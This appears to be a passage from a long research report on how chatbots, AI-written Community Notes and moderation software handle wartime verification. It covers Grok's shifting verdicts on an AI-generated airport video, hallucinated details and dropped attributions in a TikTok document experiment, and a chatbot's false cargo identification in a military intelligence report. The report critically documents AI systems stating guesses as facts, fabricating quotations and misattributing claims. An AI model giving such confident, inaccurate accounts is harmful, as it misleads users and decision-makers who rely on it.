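| Corroboration | Traces each report to its origin | Treats several pages as support | Six of 11 chatbots repeated the cargo plane story |
| Attribution | Names whoever made the claim | Blurs who said what | Meta AI credited *Le Point* with a claim from a video impersonating the magazine |
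| Confidence | States a likelihood and the reasons for it | Uses words with no fixed meaning | Grok gave opposite "likely" verdicts on one video |
| Record | Saves the evidence and logs the method | Gives an answer that may change next time | Grok's verdicts varied from one minute to the next |
| Correction | Publishes what was wrong | Gives later users a different answer | Grok's correction about the Efe video did not spread as its mistake had |

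The professional column describes a standard that newsrooms often miss. Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, a study from the 2010s, found that very few newsrooms used systematic verification procedures and that journalists felt they lacked the expertise. Wardle cites two academic studies of the BBC and Al Jazeera Arabic in which staff carried out the checks but rarely shared the results with their audience, so viewers had little more evidence to judge by than chatbot users do.

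An endnote in an intelligence report lets a colleague find the evidence, but a similar-looking link in a chatbot's answer may lead nowhere. In a test that the Tow Center published in March 2025, 154 of the citations that Grok 3 gave in response to 200 prompts led to error pages. Newer models may well do better on this, but even a working link can fail to support the claim, as with the NBC link that Grok gave for its Peshawar claim. That is harder for a reader to notice than a dead link.

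OHCHR warns investigators about circular reporting, in which several sources repeat a claim from a single origin and so appear to confirm it. Professionals therefore ask what each report relies on. In the cargo plane case, NewsGuard looked beyond the newspaper reports and checked the flight histories. A model with web access could often trace a claim this way too, since many articles name their sources, but it would have to open the articles instead of counting headlines.

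OHCHR requires teams that use automated tools to monitor the web to record each tool's name and version and the information entered into it. A chatbot user often cannot see the queries it ran or the results it rejected, and the company may replace the model without the user noticing. When a verdict changes, outsiders cannot tell whether new evidence arrived, the search returned different pages, or the model produced a different answer by chance. Grok leaves a better record than most chatbots because it replies in public, which allowed researchers to compare its verdicts on the airport video, but those replies record only its conclusions.

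### When an opinion becomes a fact

A newsroom experiment shows that a model can get attribution wrong even when it has the right documents. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three tools documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The researchers wrote five queries, from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed questions about particular court cases, and ran each with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so it produced 10 answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM produced 15 each.

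One of the researchers read each sentence of every answer and marked hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the documents did not support. Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers.

The models added confident descriptions that had no basis in the text, such as stating that an article was written for a general audience. These were more common than invented names and numbers, although several answers contained fabricated quotations. The models also dropped attributions, presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing as a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and concerns quoted in a news article as their own claims. In one of the most serious errors, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that did not appear in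 the document it cited.

War reporting often shows uncertainty mainly by attributing claims to a source. "The army says it hit a weapons store" may accurately report what the army said, while "The army hit a weapons store" presents the claim as fact even if others say the building was a bakery. Every name, place and number in the shorter sentence could match the source, so a fact-checker who looked only at those would miss the change. Hagar and colleagues therefore advise journalists to check who made each claim as carefully as they check the facts.

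The experiment is too small to give a precise error rate, as the researchers acknowledge, and only one person judged the answers. NotebookLM's advantage is also uncertain. If all 40 answers had been equally likely to contain an error, there would still be about a 7% chance that NotebookLM produced two or fewer of the 12 flawed ones. The tools date from July and August 2025, so newer versions may make fewer mistakes.

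The task was easier in one important respect than verifying breaking news, because the researchers supplied the documents and the models did not have to find sources, date them or notice a fake. Better search would therefore not have prevented these errors.

### The first headlines on the al-Ahli hospital explosion

Professional newsrooms made a similar mistake on 17 October 2023, when an explosion hit the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike and reported hundreds of deaths. An early *New York Times* headline read "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". A BBC correspondent speculated on air that, given the size of the explosion, it was hard to see what it could be other than an Israeli airstrike. Israel denied responsibility and blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket.

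Later evidence did not support the first accounts. US intelligence agencies assessed that Israel was probably not responsible and that the death toll was probably at the low end of a range from 100 to 300. Human Rights Watch concluded in November 2023 that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket of a type that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, though it called for a fuller investigation. Human Rights Watch could not corroborate the ministry's final count of 471 deaths. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images, disputed parts of the Israeli account.

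The *Times* headline named a source, but it put the unverified accusation first and the attribution last, and the source belonged to one side of the war. In an editors' note on 23 October, the newspaper acknowledged that its early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. The BBC accepted that its correspondent had been wrong to speculate.

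The first headlines combined three questions that needed separate evidence. An explosion had certainly occurred at the hospital, but the number of dead and the party responsible were uncertain. Many outlets carried the ministry's account, but their agreement added little evidence because they all relied on the same statement. They could have published "Explosion at Gaza hospital; officials report hundreds dead" almost as quickly and with much less risk of error.

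A chatbot that searched the web that evening would have found these headlines on some of the world's most trusted news sites. Even if it followed its sources perfectly, it could have repeated the accusation. It might also have dropped the words "Palestinians say", just as the tools in the TikTok experiment left out the senator.

The professionals' error was therefore much like a chatbot's, but readers can find the editors' note, learn what was wrong with the early coverage and hold the newspaper to its own standard. The note came six days later, which is slow for people who had acted on the first alert.

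### How often do fact-checkers disagree?

*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at posts to which users had replied with links to professional fact-checks. When a post had several such links, an average of 97.9% agreed with the majority verdict on whether the post was misleading. The figure for Community Notes, which ordinary users write, was 83.1%.

The 97.9% probably makes professionals look more consistent than they are. Only 6.3% of the posts with professional fact-checks had more than one, and some of the links may have led to the same article. Fact-checkers also choose mostly false claims, which makes agreement easy. If two people each called 92% of claims false at random, they would still agree 85% of the time:

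0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85

In the NewsBench study, experts judged factual claims from chatbots' answers about the news. Most were claims that no fact-checker would have picked out. Wilde and colleagues used a statistic called alpha to measure how well the experts agreed with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.47 on one set of claims and 0.39 on another. The experts often differed over whether a claim was accurate enough to count as true, so more senior experts settled the final labels.

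The experts also missed errors that a model caught. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the automated judge had flagged as false but other experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the model was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The review did not cover claims that the model had accepted but experts had marked false, so it does not show whether the model was more accurate overall. It shows that expert verdicts are an imperfect standard for grading chatbots, especially when a claim's accuracy depends on a single word.

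### What speed and coverage are worth

Professional checking takes several people. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how a researcher at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia drafts a fact-check, an expert asks the researcher about missing evidence, and the whole team discusses the verdict. At FactCheck.org, four people revise most items. Such reviews catch mistakes that one person would miss, but they limit how much an organisation can publish.

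*Fact-check? True!* (2026) draws on a database of English-language fact-checks covering 118,112 claims, which 39 organisations checked between 1995 and 2025, an average of about 3,800 a year. By comparison, people asked Grok about the war between Israel and Iran in more than 100,000 posts in three days in June 2025. Many of those posts concerned the same few pictures, so the number of separate claims was much smaller. Even so, most people who asked could not have expected a professional to check their question that week.

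Professionals also rarely publish confirmation that a claim is true. Fact-checkers rated only 8% of the claims in the database true, whereas Grok, when it gave a true or false answer, judged 51.4% of posts true. Fact-checkers select claims that are suspicious, widespread and possible to check, while Grok takes whatever users send, so the difference does not mean that Grok is too trusting. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions directly, rated 73.7% of its claims true.

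Professional fact-checkers publish far more articles about fakes than about authentic pictures, which leaves a gap for someone holding an authentic photograph of a new attack. Fact-checkers will probably write about the picture only if people dispute it, as happened with the Minab cemetery photograph. Until then, a chatbot can find news reports, translate a sign or suggest a street to compare with satellite pictures, and these leads are useful if the user can check them. But when the chatbot searches fact-checkers' archives for a verdict, it will find mostly articles about fakes, and it may wrongly label a new photograph as fake because it resembles one of them.

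## What happens when platforms use models to check and moderate posts?

On X, Grok answers within minutes when users tag it under a post, and AI writers drafted more than half of the Community Notes that appeared in June 2026. Grok's verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers slightly less often than the professionals' verdicts match each other. Notes take hours to appear, and most never do, because they need agreement from people who usually disagree. Platforms have also made mistakes when removing or labeling wartime posts. Meta took down authentic footage of the war between Israel and Hamas, and it left an AI-generated video of damage in Haifa without a warning.

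### Grok in the first days of the Israel–Iran war

DFRLab used a monitoring tool to collect about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, flagged nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, including indirect references such as mentions of Hezbollah. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification. The study gives no error rate for the 130,000 posts, and its findings on accuracy come from a few viral posts that users repeatedly asked Grok about.

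One was the generated video of a bombed airport. The user who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. They tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and 34% confirmed damage at some airport. Some replies cited lettering that read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. If the replies varied independently, two people who each asked once had about a 45% chance that one would get confirmation and the other would not:

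2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.45

The note first appears in a screenshot from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, but some later replies still described the video as real.

Grok also gave a wrong answer based on accurate news reports. When users asked about a generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it cited CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN coverage of Iranian strikes and answered that the video appeared to be real, though the coverage established only that strikes had happened.

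Grok was more consistent about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. It replied more than 170 times that it could not verify the rumour. This was reasonable, but Grok could have gone further, because the user who posted the rumour had also posted it as an April Fool's joke.

During the 2026 Iran war, Grok's answers could also depend on the user's language. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* describes an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. Grok told users who asked in English that the video showed Iranian strikes on Israel, and told those who asked in Arabic that it was linked to Gaza.

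### How often does Grok agree with professionals?

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, and compared the bots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check? True!* gives results from a later version of the study that covered more posts.

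| Who agreed | First version, 100 posts | Later version, 188 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Two fact-checkers | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The gap between Grok and the professionals shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, partly because the professionals agreed with each other less often on the larger set of posts. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that Grok improved.

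Many disagreements are also matters of degree, such as whether a post is false or only misleading, so they don't show that Grok errs 42% of the time. When *@Grok Is This True?* compared Grok with Perplexity, the two gave the same rating to 52.6% of posts and opposite verdicts, one true and one false, to 13.6%. Their ratings differed by less on the remaining third.

None of these figures is specific to breaking news. Indicator, a publication on online deception, says Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against relying on it for a single check of fast-moving news or conflict imagery. That advice fits the case of the airport video, where most replies avoided the error but about a third of users still got a wrong answer.

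Grok also rarely declines to give a verdict. In Wack and Warren's sample from January and February 2026, it declined to give one on 2.1% of the posts it answered questions about and gave a mixed verdict on another 20%. War and geopolitics was the largest named topic, with 4,530 posts. Across all topics, 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, so a user who wanted to check the verdict would usually have had to find sources themselves.

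Most of these replies reach few people besides the person who asked. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X and found that the median reply had 44 views. But a reply can still influence the person who asked for it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by these bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. People presumably also move towards the bot's answer when it is wrong.

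### How a note reaches readers

A Community Note starts as a proposal that only contributors to the programme can see. They rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm decides whether everyone else will see it. A simple majority isn't enough. The algorithm looks for approval from people who have disagreed about earlier notes, by fitting each rating to roughly this equation:

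rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one political camp likes a note, the last term explains its ratings and the helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when people on both sides approve. The algorithm also pulls the score towards zero when there are few ratings, so in practice a note needs about ten ratings.

Suppose someone posts the 2023 bakery picture as "Velm tonight", and a contributor writes a note identifying the original fire. If supporters of one army rate the note helpful and supporters of the other rate it unhelpful, the note stays hidden even though it is correct. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one.

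Notes that do appear can work well. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, and another that found 97% of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate. However, people writing notes about vaccines can cite a large medical literature, and nothing comparable exists for an explosion that happened two hours ago.

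### Models as note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models should write notes, but that only people should rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Outside developers can run an AI writer if its 50 most recent test notes pass three automated checks. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough of them must address the post's claims without giving an opinion. None of the checks tests whether a note is true, so the people who rate the notes have to judge that.

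The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built. It works in five steps:

1. It takes posts from feeds that X assembles from users' requests for notes and from signals such as "@grok is this true?". A small classifier predicts which posts are likely to end up with a visible note.
2. Two versions of Grok research each chosen post, with access to the web and to public posts on X. Each can write up to three drafts or decline.
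3. Other models reject weak drafts. If a draft states that a video is old, one of them compares screenshots and requires the cited source to contain exactly the same footage.
4. Contributors rate the note.
5. Software deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings, and may try again with a revised version one hour and three hours later.

The screenshot comparison is meant to catch errors like Grok's claim that the Minab school video came from Peshawar. It is less useful for a newly generated video, which may have no original to find.

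The classifier in the first step also dropped about a quarter of the posts in the largest feed that people had found worth correcting. That feed included 73.4% of the posts on which a person had written a successful note, and 55.8% remained after the classifier discarded those it rated as unpromising. The classifier is also designed to skip posts with few views, which could include early reports from a small town.

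### Are the model-written notes better?

Two studies appear to disagree:

| Study | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compares all notes by AI writers with all notes by people, but the two groups write about different posts, and people spend much of their effort flagging cryptocurrency spam. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. When a post had both kinds of note, people had written theirs first in 66% of cases, and the human notes had collected more ratings.

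Li and Bakker therefore also compared the individual ratings, which is a fairer comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. Left-leaning raters showed a similar preference, but the difference among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01. Raters tended to find the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. These results suggest that a well-built AI writer can produce notes that people like at least as much as the average volunteer's. But the AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which are common in current wars.

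People can also like a note that is wrong. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC video of a Boston protest was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the video was new and that contributors never approved the note. Screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. Another AI draft said that a September 2025 event took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, an error similar to ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture. Raters kept that draft hidden.

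### Notes still come late

The delays in this table have different starting points, so they can't be added together.

| What happened | Median delay | Counted from | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok replied | 2.7 minutes | The user's question | March to May 2025 |
| Grok replied | 59 seconds | The user's question | January to February 2026 |
| Someone wrote the first note | 10 hours | The original post | March to May 2025 |
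| A note first appeared publicly | 21 hours | The original post | March to May 2025 |
| A note appeared publicly | 7.3 hours | The first question to Grok | January to February 2026 |
| An AI note got a verdict | 6.0 hours | The note's submission | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| A human note got a verdict | 6.3 hours | The note's submission | September 2025 to March 2026 |

Models write notes quickly, but the notes still have to wait for people to rate them, and the difference between 6.0 and 6.3 hours is not statistically significant. *Needs More Ratings* reports that, historically, posts had already received roughly 80% of their engagement by the time a note appeared.

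AI writers have become faster since then. In June 2026, when Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Its notes made up 52% of notes shown and 55% of all note views. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of visible notes has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived.

The effect on human participation is less clear. Among posts with a visible note in June 2026, 42% had only AI proposals. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but people may also have stopped looking. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated what would have happened to Community Notes without Grok. They found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. That was before any AI writer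 joined, so Grok's instant answers may have reduced people's interest in slower ones. R Street Institute, by contrast, found the number of human notes stayed fairly stable during the first seven months of AI writing.

The volunteers still matter most for new events. On 30% of posts with a visible note, only people had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes do especially well on fast-changing topics.

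Notes also cannot correct every kind of error, because X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes that flagged a post as misleading, but readers saw none of them. AI writers cannot submit such notes. When people called the Minab photographs fake, a note could correct a post that made the accusation, but it could not appear under the authentic photograph to confirm where it came from.

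### Can chatbots end up confirming each other?

Grok cites Community Notes, and versions of Grok now write many of those notes. The note-writing models can search public posts on X, where Grok's replies also appear, and they receive links to X posts that users suggest as sources. In spring 2025, Bobek and colleagues found that posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a visible note. By June 2026, those questions were one of the signals used to select posts for the AI note writers.

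These connections could make one mistake appear to be confirmed several times. Suppose a model drafts a note that wrongly dates the resident's photograph from Velm to 2023, and raters believe it. Grok then cites the note when someone asks about the picture. A user who sees both may think two sources agree, although Grok's answer relies on the note. If people post screenshots of that answer, the next search may find those too.

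None of these studies traced a false claim through the whole of such a loop. The Boston protest note went part of the way, from an AI draft to screenshots to a senator's post, but contributors withheld their approval of it. Their votes are the system's main protection, which would weaken if they began to ask Grok how to vote.

The same connections also spread good evidence when someone has done the original work. On the day of the Minab strike, the Persian-language fact-checkers at Factnameh began tracing footage to the school. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. ASL19 collected only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the count does not measure how often Grok missed its findings,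 and other replies were still placing the Minab footage in Pakistan. AI note writers also rely heavily on reporters and fact-checkers, and Reuters, the BBC and AFP are among the sources they cite most. If those organisations publish less, or block the programs that chatbots use to read websites, the models will draw more on each other's work. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked such programs and 22.6% did not know whether they did.

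### How software applies a moderation rule

A note adds information to a post, while moderation can remove the post, hide it behind a warning or reduce how many people see it. Platforms use several kinds of software for this, and people often call all of them AI:

- **File matching** compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images and videos that the platform has already banned.
- **A classifier** learns one category, such as graphic violence, from thousands of labelled examples. It gives each post a score, and the platform acts on posts above a chosen threshold.
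- **A language model** can read the written policy together with the post and answer whether the post breaks it. The company can change the rule by rewriting the text instead of training a new classifier.

Language models are better suited than classifiers to rules with exceptions. A policy might ban posts that celebrate violence but allow posts that condemn or document it. A language model can use the caption to tell which kind a post is, while a classifier trained to recognise blood may give both the same score.

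However, whether a post about a novel event breaks a rule often depends on facts that the post doesn't contain. Suppose an uncaptioned video from Velm shows soldiers beating a prisoner. It may be evidence of a crime, a warning from a neighbour, propaganda from the soldiers' own unit, or more than one of these. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied partly on execution videos circulating on social media. A rule against glorifying violence could justify removing such a video, even though prosecutors need it.

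Written warnings raise a similar problem. The post "Stay away from the market, they are shelling it" could save lives if it is true and cause panic if it is false. Even a model that interprets the post and the policy correctly has no way to choose the right action when nobody has yet established whether the market is being shelled.

Platforms use software for different parts of this work. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using language models to get a second opinion on some posts before taking action. It has also ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced a version of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues report that TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. X has no third-party fact-checking programme, according to Euronews. In its note system, older classifiers select posts and delete weak notes, language models write drafts,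 and people decide what appears. A platform's count of "automated" removals may cover any of the three kinds of software, so it is a poor measure of how well language models moderate.

### Authentic videos removed, a fake one left up

In December 2023, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that Meta had wrongly removed two videos of the war between Israel and Hamas (Weatherbed, 2023, *Meta’s Oversight Board says it unfairly removed videos of Israel-Hamas war*). One showed casualties at al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and the other showed an Israeli woman pleading with her kidnappers. The Board warned that such removals could restrict access to information about the war.

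Those decisions concerned older classifiers. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, Meta lowered the score at which its software removed posts. The software then took down the hospital video and rejected the user's appeal, and no person reviewed either action.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of lowering the threshold. Suppose people upload 10,000 videos from Velm, of which 500 break the rules. At the normal threshold, the classifier removes 300 rule-breaking videos and 190 legitimate ones. At the lower threshold, it removes 450 rule-breaking videos and 950 legitimate ones. The platform removes 50% more rule-breaking videos, but the share of removals that are mistakes rises from 39% to 68%.

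In the other case, Meta did too little. During the war of June 2025, a Facebook account posted a 23-second video of damaged buildings with the text "Live now - Haifa". The account claimed to be a news outlet, but someone in the Philippines ran it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*. The video had more than 700,000 views. Independent fact-checkers had found that what appeared to be the same video was AI-generated. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) records that the company still found no breach of its misinformation policy and left the video up.

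In March 2026, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision not to add a "high risk" label, which would have told viewers that software had created or altered the video. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) also calls for separate rules on AI-generated content, stronger detection tools and more information about where images and videos come from. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Board called the June 2025 war an "inflection point" for deceptive generated content and said such content had since spread across several platforms during crises in Iran and Venezuela.

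Labeling is a better remedy than removal here. The Haifa video was fake, but Iranian missiles did hit Israel during that war, and a label can tell viewers that the video is fake without implying that the attacks never happened. Labeling also does less damage if the detector is wrong, because an authentic video would stay online for someone to check.

### Arabic, Hebrew and the loss of evidence

Moderation errors do not affect both sides of a war equally. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, and had more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew at the time, so its software would have searched for hostile posts only in Arabic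 even if they were equally common in both languages.

A language model could reduce this imbalance, because one model can apply the same written rule in many languages without a separate classifier for each. But the model could still be more accurate in some languages than in others. Chatbots did worse on news in Hindi than in Arabic or English, and Grok gave different false accounts of one missile video in Arabic and English. We therefore can't infer from BSR's findings whether today's models remove too much Arabic content or too little Hebrew content.

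Removal can also destroy evidence. In 2017, after YouTube introduced machine learning to find extremist videos, it took down footage and entire channels that documented the war in Syria, then restored some of them after complaints. In 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts that its reports had cited as evidence of abuses and found that about 11% were no longer available. Users may have deleted some of these posts themselves, so platforms may not have removed all of them. These cases, too, predate moderation by language models.

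Posts still disappear at a similar rate. Wack and Warren collected the posts that users had asked Grok about in early 2026. By August, 11.5% of them had been deleted, made private or removed. An investigator who started work that month could not have retrieved the missing posts from X, though most were not evidence of war crimes.

The Human Rights Watch figure also covers only posts that an investigator had found and cited before they vanished. If software removes a video within seconds of upload, nobody outside the platform may know it existed. If the person who filmed it has lost the phone or been killed, the platform may hold the only copy.

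## What happens when models sort intelligence and conflict reports?

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Officials found the mistake when aircraft were already in the air. Language models let analysts cover far more material than they could read themselves, and two models trained to sort accounts of African conflicts did so with 94% to 97% accuracy. But a model can also present a guess as an established fact, and the person who acts on it may see only the finished text.

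### How a guess turns into a fact

Triage usually involves six steps, and software can do any of them. Suppose an aid agency collects 4,000 messages about Velm on the night of 4 May. One resident, who has not seen the clinic, writes, "People are saying a shell may have hit the clinic. I can see smoke over there."

| Step | What the software does | What becomes of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Gathers messages, posts and field reports | The original wording |
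| Translating | Puts them into the staff's language | "A shell has reportedly hit the clinic. There is smoke." |
| Sorting | Assigns a category and a priority | Attack on a medical facility, urgent |
| Merging | Groups messages about the same event | Four reports of a hit on the clinic |
| Drafting | Summarises each group | "Multiple sources report that shelling hit the clinic." |
| Passing on | Sends the summary to whoever decides | "Velm clinic hit." |

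Each step is defensible on its own. "Reportedly" is a fair translation of "people are saying", although it drops the "may". The category fits a message about a shelled clinic, but it leaves no way to record doubt. The software counted the other three messages in the group as separate reports, although they are copies of the first. Someone sending ambulances based on the last line would not know that nobody had seen any damage.

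Small losses add up along the way. If each of the five steps after collection preserved the resident's doubt 95% of the time (an invented figure), the doubt would survive all five only about 77% of the time:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A later step cannot restore what an earlier one lost unless the software or a person goes back to the original message.

Triage also produces false rejections that are hard to notice. Suppose 20 of the 4,000 messages are important and the staff have time to read 200. A model that puts 18 of the 20 among those 200 has done very well, since a random selection would include about one. The other two are among the 3,800 messages that nobody reads. A spot check of 100 of those would have only about a 5% chance of finding either one.

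### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese vessel in the region had parts for a nuclear weapons programme on board. CNN published the story on 18 September. Summaries by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and by The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* give this sequence:

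1. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
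4. Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

The third step caused much of the harm. Before that, the claim was a chatbot's answer to one analyst's question. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

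A manifest lists the cargo that a shipper has declared. Linking that cargo to a weapons programme requires an inference, because many pumps, valves and metal parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, so a reader should have been able to tell which claims came from the manifest and which were inferred. It is unclear whether the report made that distinction.

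The officials who stopped the operation did what a human check is supposed to do, but very late. If they had read the report more closely before anyone planned a boarding, the same discovery would have taken an hour or two of an analyst's time.

Questions about rare cargo are also likely to produce false alarms, even when a chatbot is very accurate. Suppose analysts ask about 10,000 ships, one of which is carrying nuclear components. The chatbot correctly flags that ship but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 11 ships, about ten of them wrongly. These numbers are invented, but an error rate of 0.1% is far lower than any chatbot achieved on the BBC's news questions.

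### How firm is the evidence about the ship?

The whole account relies on anonymous sources, and some details have fewer sources than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage in which CNN attributed each detail.

| Detail | CNN's anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
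| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Four sources are a reasonable basis for reporting the central event, though they may have learned about it from the same briefing. The claim about a war is much weaker. A boarding would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, but one person's opinion cannot establish how China would have responded. Slashdot nevertheless stated as fact in its full headline that the false intelligence almost made the US military start a war with China. It dropped the attribution, much as the software in Velm dropped the resident's "may".

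Many outlets covered the story in the following days, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Schuler, The Maritime Executive and the AFP article that The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) all relied on CNN, and none found a new witness.

According to Schuler, CNN asked the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific for comment and got no reply. AFP got no immediate answer from US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region. Coverage over the next few days included no official confirmation or denial.

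CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and AFP noted that the destination was also missing. The follow-up articles name neither the ship nor the chatbot. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls the mistake a hallucination and writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion. CNN, as quoted by Slashdot, says only that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". The chatbot may have invented an item, misread a real one, or relied on a false claim on a public website. Better search might prevent the last of these errors but not the first two.

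CNN's sources also told it that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. That would mean the ship case was not isolated, but the error rate can't be estimated without knowing how many errors there were and how often analysts use chatbots.

### Why people trust a finished report

Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results or applying their own judgement. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Defense One also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. A Chinese cargo ship carrying nuclear components during a war would be such an exception, and an analyst who felt something was off would have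 had good reason to ask for the manifest.

The Wharton finding concerns people who know they are using a model. The commanders who received the ship report were worse off, because officials learned of the AI's role only when they looked into the report just before the operation. A reader who does not know that a chatbot produced a conclusion has no reason to look for the mistakes chatbots typically make.

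Governments have mostly worried about AI in the systems that control weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that this focus is too narrow, because AI in the wider network of supporting systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they use for nuclear decisions. The ship report fits that concern, since the mistake put aircraft in the air without an AI system having to control a weapon.

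### Battles mistaken for attacks on civilians

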